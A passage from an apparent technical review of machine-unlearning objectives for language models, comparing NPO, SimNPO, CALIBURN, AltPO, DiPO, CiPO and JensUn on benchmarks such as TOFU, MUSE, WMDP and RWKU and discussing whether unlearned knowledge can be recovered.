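At β = 0.1, answers of about 23 tokens take the fewest steps to unlearn. An answer of 100 tokens takes about ten times as many steps as one of 10 tokens, because its total log-ratio is already large and its gradient weight is therefore small. The direction of the length bias may therefore depend on β and on the answer lengths in the dataset.

Their experiment on memorization is more convincing. They split the Forget05 authors into two halves and trained the original model on only one half and the retain set. Then they used each method to unlearn both halves.

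| Score | Original model | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorized half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, other half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Only the memorized answers could become much less likely. NPO still weights all the answers equally at the start, because its weight is 1 for every answer whose probability has not yet changed.

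A second objection is that because all the weights start at 1, NPO begins as gradient ascent and protects the model only after it has changed. Fan and colleagues found that most weights were still near 1 in the first epoch, and that NPO's utility dropped further in the early epochs than SimNPO's.

### SimNPO

Simply deleting π_ref from NPO's weight doesn't work, because the rest of the fraction cancels to a constant and gradient ascent returns. SimNPO instead borrows the score of SimPO, the average log-probability per token. Write a for log π(y|x) divided by the answer's length L. Then

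SimNPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−βa − γ)

The offset γ also comes from SimPO. Larger values lowered utility, so Fan and colleagues set it to zero by default. The gradient is then

(1/L) · 2σ(βa) · ∇ log π(y|x)

NPO compares the rejected answer with an imaginary response whose probability stays at its starting value, while SimNPO compares it with an imaginary text that the model is certain to write. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that SimNPO's weight therefore depends only on how likely the answer is under the current model. The table gives the factor 2σ(βa) at β = 2.5, which is within the range that Fan and colleagues searched.

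| Average log-probability per token | Typical token probability | Factor 2σ(βa) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.013 |

From the first step, an answer the model has memorized gets nearly the full update, while one it has barely learned gets almost none. Dividing by the answer length L keeps long answers from dominating the updates.

SimNPO removes NPO's reference model and also divides by answer length, and some of the gain comes from the division. As β goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's log-probability divided by its length. On Forget05, with a retain loss, this version had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient difference, even though neither uses a reference model.

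Fan and colleagues also tested both objections on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences of ten possible states. Sequences in the retain set moved mostly among states 1 to 3, those in the first forget group among states 4 to 6, and those in the second among states 7 to 9. In the first experiment, sequences in the second forget group had 5 states and all others had 20. To forget the short sequences as thoroughly as a retrained model, NPO had to lose more performance on the retain set than SimNPO did. In the second experiment, all sequences had 20 states, but the original model had never seen the second forget group. For the same loss of performance on the retain set, NPO left a wider gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did.

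On TOFU itself, SimNPO came out ahead on both scores. All the methods in the table except gradient ascent include a retain loss.

| Method | Forget05: forget quality | Forget05: utility | Forget10: forget quality | Forget10: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
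| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

NPO improves on gradient difference far more than SimNPO improves on NPO. On Forget10, SimNPO's clearest advantage is in utility, which matches the original model's. NPO's sample answers sometimes contain stray German words such as "Hinweis" or repeat a sentence. SimNPO's mostly do not, though both models answered one question about an author's style by repeating the word "running".

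The MUSE benchmark uses real text, with one task on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books. It scores a model's ability to quote a text separately from its knowledge of the facts in that text. A leakage score measures how easily a test can detect that the model trained on the forget set, and the target is zero. These are the results for news.

| Model | Quoting forget set | Facts in forget set | Leakage | Facts in retain set |
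|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |

SimNPO is closer to the retrained model in three of the four columns, but neither method is close. Models unlearned with either method reproduce far less of the articles' wording than the retrained model, which was never trained on the articles, but more of their facts. The losses lower the probability of particular wordings, and a model can still produce the facts in other words. On the books, SimNPO scored twice as high as NPO on knowledge of the retain set (48.3 against 23.7), though the retrained model scored 74.5.

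Utility also fell in the experiments on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Both methods cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59% to 44% with NPO and 48% with SimNPO. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that any method that works by moving a model away from its trained state will lose some utility.

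### Drift without a reference model

Dropping the reference model also removes NPO's limit on the total fall in an answer's log-probability. At β = 0.1, NPO's gradient weight is close to zero once that fall reaches 50 nats, whatever the answer's length. If a memorized answer of 200 tokens falls to an average log-probability a of −1, it has lost about 200 nats. NPO's weight would then be about four in a billion, while SimNPO's factor 2σ(βa) would still be 0.15 at β = 2.5. SimNPO's forget loss doesn't refer to the original model, so only the retain loss can keep the trained model close to it.

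Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this worry in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 100 facts about minor historical topics such as the Cod Wars. An automated judge compared each unlearned model's general chat answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 0.5 means no loss of quality. NPO scored 0.27, and SimNPO, whose text was very repetitive, scored 0.10. SimNPO also forgot less, still giving the right answer to at least one wording of 32% of the questions, compared with 6% for NPO.

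But in a second task, where a different model was trained to forget ten famous people, the win rates were 0.48 for NPO and 0.47 for SimNPO. Removing the reference model evidently doesn't always cause drift. SimNPO depends more on the retain loss to prevent drift, and the right weight for that loss may differ between datasets.

### Bounded and reweighted successors

Other methods try to control how far unlearning moves the model without supplying a replacement answer. A bounded unlearning loss need not involve a log-probability. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) replaced the gradient ascent term with an inverted hinge loss and kept much more utility on TOFU.

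*Stable Forgetting* (2025) keeps gradient ascent and limits the parameters instead. It shows that gradient ascent on the usual training loss can make the weights and gradients in a model's feedforward layers grow uncontrollably. To prevent this, it passes the added LoRA-style weights through a sine function, whose output stays between -1 and 1. The paper reports improvements of up to eleven orders of magnitude in the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Such figures are less dramatic than they sound when forget quality is a p-value, since a rise from 10⁻¹² to 0.1 covers eleven orders of magnitude.

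*IMU* (2025) agrees that reference model bias is a problem but addresses it with a different weight. It estimates the influence of each forget example and applies stronger unlearning to the more influential ones.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, go back to the Bradley-Terry model and change what competes. Instead of comparing two answers, they compare two models as possible sources of the same answer, and training lowers the probability that the current model is the source. With the original model as the rival, this is NPO without its factor of 2/β. CALIBURN replaces the rival with 1 − π, computed from the current model and held constant while taking the gradient. (This is not a real language model, since the values don't add up to one over the vocabulary.) It also applies the loss to each token separately, which gives a token of probability π the weight

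β · π^β / (π^β + (1 − π)^β)

At β = 2, the weight is 1.98 for a token with probability 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1. Training therefore pushes down the probability of tokens that the model still predicts confidently much more than that of tokens that are already unlikely.

Yang and colleagues compared methods on WMDP's biology questions. The first three methods in the table trained only on the forget data. RMU, which disrupts internal activations, also used retain data.

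| Method | Biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| NPO | 62.7% | 56.9% |
| SimNPO | 27.1% | 47.4% |
| CALIBURN | 28.4% | 51.4% |
| RMU with retain data | 31.9% | 57.2% |

Models trained with CALIBURN forgot roughly as much as those trained with SimNPO and lost less general knowledge. NPO caused almost no forgetting here, but it cut biology accuracy to 26% in Fan and colleagues' experiment with the same base model. Yang and colleagues trained only selected layers and used no retain data, and their settings differed in other ways. Because NPO's results vary this much between papers, small differences between methods are hard to trust.

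An ablation tests CALIBURN's two changes separately. With 132 questions and answers about Harry Potter as the forget set, the full method reduced a score for knowledge of the books from 40.0 to 0.7. The score fell only to 21.2 with the original model as the rival, and to 35.0 with the loss applied to whole answers. Both weaker versions also scored about one point higher on MMLU, so part of the difference may be that they changed the model less.

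Retain data still helped. When Yang and colleagues used the full text of the books and added a KL penalty on retain data, CALIBURN's knowledge score fell from 2.3 to 0, and its MMLU accuracy rose from 52.2% to 59.5%, one point below the original model. The same penalty raised NPO's MMLU accuracy from 54.8% to 59.5%, but it also raised NPO's knowledge score from 25.2 to 33.6, so the model had forgotten less.

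## Unlearning with a replacement answer

NPO lowers the probability of the answer to be forgotten but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Several methods add a replacement answer by restoring DPO's chosen response, which NPO omits. These replacements range from stock refusals to false answers that the model writes itself.

### What goes missing without a chosen response

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked at what unlearned models write about the fictitious authors in TOFU. When asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, who was a civil engineer, one model unlearned with NPO produced a string of fragments that began "bHs she San's".

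Neither of TOFU's two scores measures this problem. Forget quality doesn't depend on the text the model generates, and model utility covers only questions outside the forget set. Gibberish can also harm privacy, because an outsider can infer from it which author's data the developer removed.

Mekala and colleagues therefore added two metrics. Forget utility is the share of answers to forget-set questions that GPT-4o mini judges coherent and consistent with the question. A coherent refusal counts, and so does a plausible false answer, but an answer that changes the author's name does not. Cleanness indistinguishability uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that each answer is not gibberish. The score is the p-value from comparing these estimates with those for the retrained model's answers, using the same test as forget quality. On Forget10, the NPO model's forget utility was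 only 20%.

### Stock refusals

The simplest replacement is a refusal. The rejected response is the old answer, and the chosen response comes from a list of about 100 phrases such as "I don't know". The loss is ordinary DPO, usually with a retain loss added.

The refusals tend to spread to questions that the model should still answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trace this to the similarity of the questions. Training the model to refuse a question about a forgotten author also makes it more likely to refuse a similar question about a retained one. The usual retain loss raises the probability of the correct answer but has no term that lowers the probability of a refusal.

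In one run on Forget05, fine-tuning a model on refusals with a retain loss hardly changed the probability of correct answers on the retain set, but the model's written answers there got worse almost as fast as on the forget set. Both can happen because the probability score averages over the tokens of the correct answer, each predicted from the correct tokens before it. Suppose, for example, that an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, and training lowers the first to 0.45 by raising "I", the start of a refusal, to 0.50. The average falls only to 0.925, but a model that always writes its most likely token now begins with "I" and refuses.

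The damage was severe with real people. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 20 well-known individuals and tested it on 20 others. With refusal pairs and a retain loss, utility on the others, a harmonic mean like TOFU's model utility, fell from 0.61 to zero. Accuracy fell only from 64% to 62% on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but from 51% to 9% on TriviaQA, whose short factual questions resemble the forget set.

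Their remedy is another pairwise logistic loss, this time on the retain set. The correct answer is the chosen response, a stock refusal is the rejected one, and the score is the plain log-probability:

answer preservation loss = −(1/β) · log σ(β · [log π(answer) − log π(refusal)])

At β = 0.1, the gradient weight is 0.02 when the answer leads the refusal by 40 nats and 0.38 when it leads by 5, so the loss has little effect until refusals start to spread. When Yuan and colleagues combined this loss with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals instead of DPO pairs, utility on the other people was 0.53 and TriviaQA accuracy was 34%, with nearly as much forgetting as before.

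This protection depends on having enough retained data. In an experiment that removed 90% of the TOFU authors in nine successive batches, the model's general knowledge collapsed towards the end. Adding unrelated instructions to the shrinking retain set largely prevented this.

The results also depend on hyperparameter tuning. On Forget10, *Distribution Preference Optimization* reports a model utility of 0.05 for refusal pairs with a retain loss, while Mekala and colleagues got 0.59 after searching over the learning rate, β and the weight of the retain loss. But only 65% of their model's answers about forgotten authors were sensible, even though the judge counts coherent refusals as sensible. One answer was "hh alloof. hopefully." Mekala and colleagues suggest that stock refusals differ so much from the model's usual answers that training has to change the weights more drastically.

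### AltPO: false answers from the model itself

Mekala and colleagues propose AltPO (alternate preference optimization), which uses chosen responses that resemble normal answers. Before unlearning, they show the model each forget-set question with its true answer and sample five alternative answers with different but plausible facts. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, the model suggested a florist and a chef, a dentist and a financial advisor, an audiologist and a veterinarian, and, twice, a chef and a scientist.

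Each false answer forms a pair with the true one, and the loss for a pair is

−(2/β) · log σ(β · [log-ratio of false answer − log-ratio of true answer])

The full loss averages this over the pairs and adds a weighted retain loss. Two passes over the five sets of pairs take as many steps as ten passes over the original questions, so the extra answers don't lengthen training.

A model trained on a single false answer may learn it as a new fact and repeat it confidently. Training on several conflicting answers should make the model less confident. Mekala and colleagues tested this on Forget10, measuring confidence as the probability that the model assigns to its own answers.

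| Model | Forget quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| AltPO, 1 false answer | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| AltPO, 2 false answers | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| AltPO, 5 false answers | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AltPO, 10 false answers | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Confidence falls steadily as the number of false answers rises. The drop in forget quality from five answers to ten may be noise, because with 400 questions the two p-values correspond to maximum gaps between the curves of only about 0.05 and 0.07.

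The main comparison on Forget10 uses Llama-2-7B-chat and averages over three seeds. All the unlearning methods except gradient ascent include a retain loss.

| Model | Forget quality | Cleanness p-value | Model utility | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.64 | 0.20 |
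| Refusal pairs | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO and NPO have about the same forget quality, so AltPO's advantage is in the text it produces. Most of the answers the judge rejected contained a slightly altered version of the author's name. Gradient ascent produces the most sensible answers, but its forget quality is far below the threshold.

Both answers in the pair are necessary. When Mekala and colleagues trained only on the false answers, forget quality was below 10⁻¹¹ with either the logistic loss or ordinary fine-tuning, so learning a new answer evidently doesn't remove the old one. They also replaced the logistic loss with a plain difference of log-probabilities, whose gradient with respect to that difference stays constant however large the difference becomes. Forget quality was then 0.14, and only about half the answers were sensible.

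The true and false answers often share most of their words, so training on these pairs risks likelihood displacement. This may matter less here than in chat training, because no particular false answer needs to stay probable, as long as the lost probability goes to other fluent text.

The false answers can also reveal the true ones, because the model that generates them has learned the true answers. Mekala and colleagues tried generating the false answers with a base model that had not been trained on TOFU, and forget quality was almost the same, at 0.71.

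The results were weaker on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The share of sensible answers was again 0.86, but the cleanness p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the model's text was easy to distinguish from the retrained model's. Model utility fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56.

### AltPO on real people

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently tests these methods on RWKU, a benchmark that targets 200 real public figures. The paper measures how many points of accuracy a model loses on retained questions for each point it loses on forgotten ones. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

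| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Retained points lost per point forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 92% | – |
| NPO | 35% | 73% | 0.33 |
| Refusal pairs | 45% | 69% | 0.54 |
| AltPO | 28% | 53% | 0.61 |

The ratio is a little unfair to AltPO, which forgot the most, because the last few points of forgetting may reduce retained accuracy the most. But AltPO lowered retained accuracy by 20 points more than NPO did, while forgetting only 7 points more. On a Mistral model, the ratios were 0.71 for AltPO and 0.51 for NPO.

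Ye and colleagues suspect that contradictions in the false training data cause some of the damage. One passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. They compared the gradients from pairs of passages about the same person. Nearly half the pairs of false passages had opposing gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. They then wrote new passages based on a single consistent false biography for each person. Training on these lowered accuracy on the forget set to 38%, compared with 49% for the contradictory passages, with about the same retained accuracy. Mixing in 10% contradictory passages removed the benefit.

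That experiment raises a problem for AltPO, which relies on conflicting answers to keep the model uncertain. But it used ordinary fine-tuning on passages, so it doesn't show that contradictions harm AltPO. Consistent false answers might do less damage but teach a false biography more firmly. Testing AltPO with them would help settle this.

### DiPO: pairs of distributions

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (October 2025) introduces DiPO, which builds both sides of the comparison from the model's own next-token probabilities. It needs no written replacement text, only the ordinary forget and retain sets.

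At each position in a text, the method selects the tokens with the highest logits under the current model, roughly the top 5% of the vocabulary. It adds α times each selected logit to itself to get a "memory" distribution, which favors the likely tokens even more. It subtracts the same amount to get a "forgetting" distribution, which favors them less. On the forget set, the forgetting distribution is the chosen side and the memory distribution is the rejected side. On the retain set, they swap roles.

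The paper writes the margin as a combination of four KL divergences. These simplify to

Δ = Σ over positions and tokens of [π_chosen(token) − π_rejected(token)] · log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

The loss is −log σ(βΔ), with β = 0.05 in the main experiments. Here Δ is DPO's difference of log-ratios, except that each term is an average over the vocabulary instead of the log-ratio of one written response.

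Suppose the next token is Hartmann's birthplace, and the candidates Ulm, Bonn and Kiel have logits of 4, 2 and 1. If the method selects only Ulm and α = 0.5, Ulm's logit becomes 6 in the memory distribution and 2 in the forgetting distribution.

| Token | Current model | Memory | Forgetting | Forgetting minus memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.42 | −0.55 |
| Bonn | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 | +0.40 |
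| Kiel | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.15 |

The last column shows the direction in which training pushes the model. Ulm becomes less likely, and its probability goes to tokens that were already plausible there. The same happens at every position in the answer, including those where the likely tokens are ordinary grammar. The paper argues that this is safe because suppressing a few harmless tokens is unlikely to make the model output the sensitive one.

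On Forget10, DiPO's forget quality averaged 0.86 at the best epoch and 0.84 at the last. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.45 at its best epoch and 0.17 at the last, so DiPO depends much less on stopping at the right time. DiPO's model utility was 0.57, compared with 0.62 before unlearning. In the paper's rerun of AltPO, the best of five seeds had a forget quality of 0.58 and a utility of 0.56, both lower than Mekala and colleagues reported.

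DiPO's result depends heavily on using the same loss for both sets. When an ordinary retain loss replaced the reversed pairs, forget quality on Forget10 fell to 3 × 10⁻⁵, although utility rose to 0.65. Combining the reversed pairs with NPO gave a utility close to zero. The paper doesn't explain why only the full combination works.

On the news task in MUSE, DiPO preserved knowledge of the retained articles well, scoring 51.5, compared with 53.8 for the retrained model and 40.5 for NPO. But its score for facts in the forgotten articles was 53.2, much closer to the original model's 62.9 than to the retrained model's 33.1. As with NPO and SimNPO, the model can still give many of the facts in other wordings. Even a sample answer that the paper marks as successful reveals the fact it was meant to forget. Asked what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, for which the correct answer is English, the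 model replied that her newest works are in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English".

### CiPO: replacing the reasoning too

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. A model that has learned to leave Hartmann's birthplace, Ulm, out of its answer could still mention it in the trace. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) therefore replaces both the trace and the answer.

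In this method, published in April 2026, the original model writes a false answer to each forget-set question, then a trace that leads to that answer. A warm-up stage fine-tunes the model on these false traces and answers, because otherwise the two responses in each pair are so similar that the margins stay small. In each later round, the current model answers the questions again, and its new trace and answer become the rejected response. The false trace and answer remain the chosen response.

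Rebuilding the pairs keeps lowering the probability of whatever the model currently reveals. With fixed rejected responses, training may instead lower the probability of wording the model no longer uses. Li and colleagues found substantially less forgetting when they kept the rejected responses fixed, and almost none after the warm-up alone.

One method for unlearning with a replacement answer uses the SimPO loss, which needs no reference model, which would still contain the fact to be forgotten. The full loss also includes a likelihood term on the false version of the fact and a retain loss.

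A realistic test used 260 questions about public figures that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reliably answered correctly, with half of them as the forget set. GPT-4o judged the answers and rated leakage in the traces from 0 to 1. The refusal methods in the table use ordinary fine-tuning rather than pairs.

| Method | Forgotten questions answered correctly | Leakage in the trace | Retained questions answered correctly |
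|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| NPO | 37% | no trace | 23% |
| Refusal in the answer only | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| Refusal in place of trace and answer | 26% | 0.25 | 39% |
| Trace that ends in a refusal | 55% | 0.53 | 50% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

CiPO was the only method in the table to keep retained accuracy near its original level. After CiPO, the model still answered about a third of the forgotten questions correctly, and leakage in the trace was still more than half its original level. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' description of the removal as complete. Training on refusals in the answer alone removed nearly all the correct answers but left most of the leakage in the trace.

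In the Forget10 task of R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, CiPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62% to 59%. NPO and all three refusal methods scored zero. However, the benchmark's released model also scored zero before any unlearning, and Li and colleagues had rejected it as damaged and trained a replacement. The NPO and refusal models also have nearly the same MMLU scores as the damaged model, so their zeros may not reflect what the unlearning methods do to an undamaged model.

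### Are the false answers misinformation?

AltPO and CiPO train a model to make false statements. This is harmless for an invented author in a benchmark, but Hartmann asked a company to delete her birthplace, and the model may now answer that she was born in Bonn. Yuan and colleagues warn that others may believe and spread such answers, and that the person might have to reveal the true facts to correct the false ones. They recommend that unlearned models avoid relevant content or openly show ignorance.

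The usual defense of false answers is that a retrained model gives them too. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained without the forget set also makes things up, which makes false answers acceptable by the standard definition of unlearning. Yuan and colleagues' own figures support the factual part of this argument, since GPT-4o classed 74% of the retrained TOFU model's answers about forgotten authors as hallucinations. But this shows only that retraining has the same problem.

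Mekala and colleagues offer two replies to the danger of false answers. First, several conflicting alternatives lower the model's confidence, so a filter on uncertain outputs could catch false answers. They didn't test such a filter, and the drop in confidence with five alternatives is modest. Second, they treat forgetting as a first step, after which developers can train any behavior they want, including refusals. That later training would need its own protection against refusals spreading to other questions.

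The comparison with retraining also doesn't cover harm outside the forget set. Ye and colleagues tested the unlearned models on HaluEval, a general benchmark for hallucination. The share of responses without hallucination fell from 71% to 45% after AltPO on Llama, and from 82% to 57% on Mistral. NPO lowered it by only 5 points on Llama and 2 on Mistral. Refusal pairs raised it to 92% on Llama, probably because refusals score well on the benchmark, but lowered it to 72% on Mistral. A retrained model has not been trained on false answers, whose effect could spread to other questions in this way.

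CiPO may also make reasoning traces misleading, because the chosen traces imitate careful checking. In one published example, the trace gives an invented author's name, includes a reminder to double-check the details, and then states that they are correct. Training on such examples rewards false claims of verification, and readers often use a trace to judge whether an answer is reliable.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues for honest refusal instead, and counts both invented answers and false claims of ignorance as failures. The main argument against refusals, apart from their tendency to spread, is that they can reveal what the developer removed. If a chatbot discusses every novelist except Hartmann, a reader may guess that she asked for deletion. For most people, this is probably less harmful than having a chatbot invent facts about them, but it could matter more to someone whose request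 is itself sensitive.

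## Tests of whether the unlearned knowledge is gone

Unlearning losses lower the probability of given answers to given questions. After training on "Where was Lena Hartmann born?", a model may stop answering "Ulm" but still name her when someone asks which novelists come from Ulm. Researchers look for remaining knowledge by rephrasing the questions, by judging what the model writes freely instead of scoring fixed sentences, and by training the model a little more on other data. In an early paper, *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that harmless changes to popular benchmarks made supposedly unlearned information accessible again, and that methods could overfit to the test questions.

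### Other questions about the same fact

A language model may have learned a scientific result that a journal later retracted. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026), Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested whether unlearning can remove such a claim. They had GPT-5 extract 438 claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. For each claim, they wrote questions in four formats, including true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank. They split the questions into two sets about the same claims, unlearned one set and tested on both.

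The table shows exact-match accuracy when unlearning used the first set. Both methods include a retain loss.

| Model and claims | Method | First set | Second set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, computer science | Original | 94% | 89% | 59% |
| | Gradient difference | 58% | 88% | 56% |
| | NPO | 82% | 90% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B, computer science | Original | 94% | 78% | 65% |
| | Gradient difference | 74% | 80% | 63% |
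| | NPO | 70% | 86% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine | Original | 72% | 56% | 65% |
| | Gradient difference | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| | NPO | 27% | 15% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, retracted papers | Original | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| | Gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| | NPO | 33% | 13% | 51% |

Gradient difference never carried over to the second set. Neither did NPO on computer science, where Llama even got better at the second set.

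NPO did lower Llama's accuracy on both sets for the medical and retracted claims, but MMLU fell by 17 and 14 points in those runs, so general damage to the model may explain much of the drop. When Paul and colleagues unlearned the second set of retracted claims instead, Llama's accuracy on that set fell to 1.8%. Guessing would score far higher on any true-or-false or multiple-choice questions in the set, so the model may have stopped answering in the expected format. However, they also report preliminary evidence that forgetting extends to open-ended questions.

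Singh and colleagues test forgetting more strictly by asking several paraphrases of each question, and also asking each one after a few unrelated questions with their answers. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model gets every version wrong. On RWKU's questions about famous people, this raised the measured accuracy of a Phi-3 model unlearned with NPO from 24% to 50%. The original model's accuracy also rose, from 61% to 79%, because any model has more chances to answer correctly when it gets more attempts. The apparent drop from NPO therefore shrank from 37 points to 28.

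A worst-case score of this kind is only informative if lucky guesses are rare. Many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model with no knowledge would probably guess right on at least one of many versions of a question. For their own dataset, Singh and colleagues therefore wrote questions whose answers are specific names, dates or places.

### Judging what the model writes

Many benchmarks score free answers by word overlap (ROUGE-L), which can rate a wrong answer above a correct one. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The answer "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5, while "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. They instead used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each answer as correct or incorrect. Six people checked 360 of these classifications and largely agreed.

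Free-form answers also reveal damage that multiple-choice tests miss. These are the fuller results of Singh and colleagues' test on 100 historical facts. A win rate of 0.5 means no loss of chat quality.

| Method | Forgotten facts still answered | Related facts answered | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 47% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
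| DPO with a replacement answer | 32% | 54% | 58.5% | 0.42 |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 57.6% | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50% | 57.7% | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12% | 59% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

SimNPO and JensUn have the same MMLU score but very different win rates. MMLU only compares the probabilities of four options, so a model can score well on it without being able to write a sentence.

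Poor tuning does not obviously explain SimNPO's weak results. Singh and colleagues tried six weights for its retain loss in a longer version of the experiment, and the win rate stayed between 0.06 and 0.12. A higher learning rate cut the forgotten facts to 8% but also cut the win rate to 0.01. But they kept the weight of the forget loss fixed.

In the longer runs, SimNPO raised accuracy on the retain questions used in training from 53% to 70%, but accuracy on held-out questions about similar topics fell from 60% to 45%. The retain loss apparently taught the model the answers to the training questions and did little to preserve its other abilities. The damage depends on the data, though, since SimNPO's win rate was nearly normal on RWKU.

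### A bounded loss with a fixed target

JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, is not a pairwise loss. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", and it measures the distance to that answer with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Here P is the model's next-token distribution and Q puts all the probability on the target token. The divergence can't exceed log 2 per token. A second term applies the same divergence to the retain set, where the target is the original model's distribution.

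Suppose the model gives the target token probability q. The total size of the gradient on the logits is 2(1 − q) for ordinary fine-tuning and q(1 − q) · log[(1 + q)/q] for JensUn. These are 2.0 and 0.007 at q = 0.001, and 1.0 and 0.27 at q = 0.5. JensUn's gradient is therefore very small at the start of training, when the retain loss has no gradient because the model hasn't changed yet, whereas NPO starts at full weight.

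A version of JensUn that used KL divergence instead of Jensen-Shannon divergence forgot almost as much but had a win rate of 0.36, so the gradient's shape seems to matter. JensUn's refusals also spread only a little to related questions. Of 4,000 answers to such questions, 4.2% were refusals or broken text, though the share reached 9% on topics close to the Cod Wars, one of the forgotten subjects.

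Singh and colleagues had no part in developing NPO or SimNPO, which makes them independent judges of those two methods but not of JensUn.

### Further training

If a model has lost a fact, training on unrelated material can't bring it back. Singh and colleagues therefore tested unlearned models by training them briefly on either the retain set or general-knowledge questions unrelated to the forgotten topics, then asking about the forgotten facts again.

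| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL divergence to a refusal | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, twice as many steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Gradient difference had hidden most of the facts rather than removed them. The table doesn't include plain NPO or SimNPO. A version of NPO designed to resist such recovery went from 15% to 58%, although Singh and colleagues say they couldn't get it to work well on this dataset even before the extra training.

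NPO did better on TOFU in *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026). Choi, Kim and colleagues unlearned a tenth of the authors in the benchmark, then trained the models on a tenth of the forgotten questions. They measured extraction strength, which is high if the model can reproduce the rest of an answer from its first few words. NPO ended with lower extraction strength than gradient difference or RMU. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test of their own method, SimNPO, and found that its forget quality stayed higher than NPO's and declined more slowly.

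The disagreement may arise because the models learned the facts at different stages of training. A TOFU model learns about its invented authors from one set of sentences in a short round of fine-tuning. The historical facts come from pretraining, where they probably appeared in many wordings and contexts.

When the extra data include some of the forgotten answers, even a model that never saw them will start to learn them. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how much an unlearned model recovers with how much a model retrained without those answers learns from the same data. A score of 1 means the unlearned model recovers no faster than the retrained model learns. The score across the paper's unlearned models was only 0.43 when measured by the truth ratio, the statistic behind TOFU's forget quality, and 0.68 when measured by extraction strength.

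Another test compared the metrics on 30 models trained with the forget-set facts and 30 trained without them. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.79 for ROUGE. However, a truth ratio that suggests the facts are gone after unlearning may not hold after further training. Extraction strength had the best overall balance.

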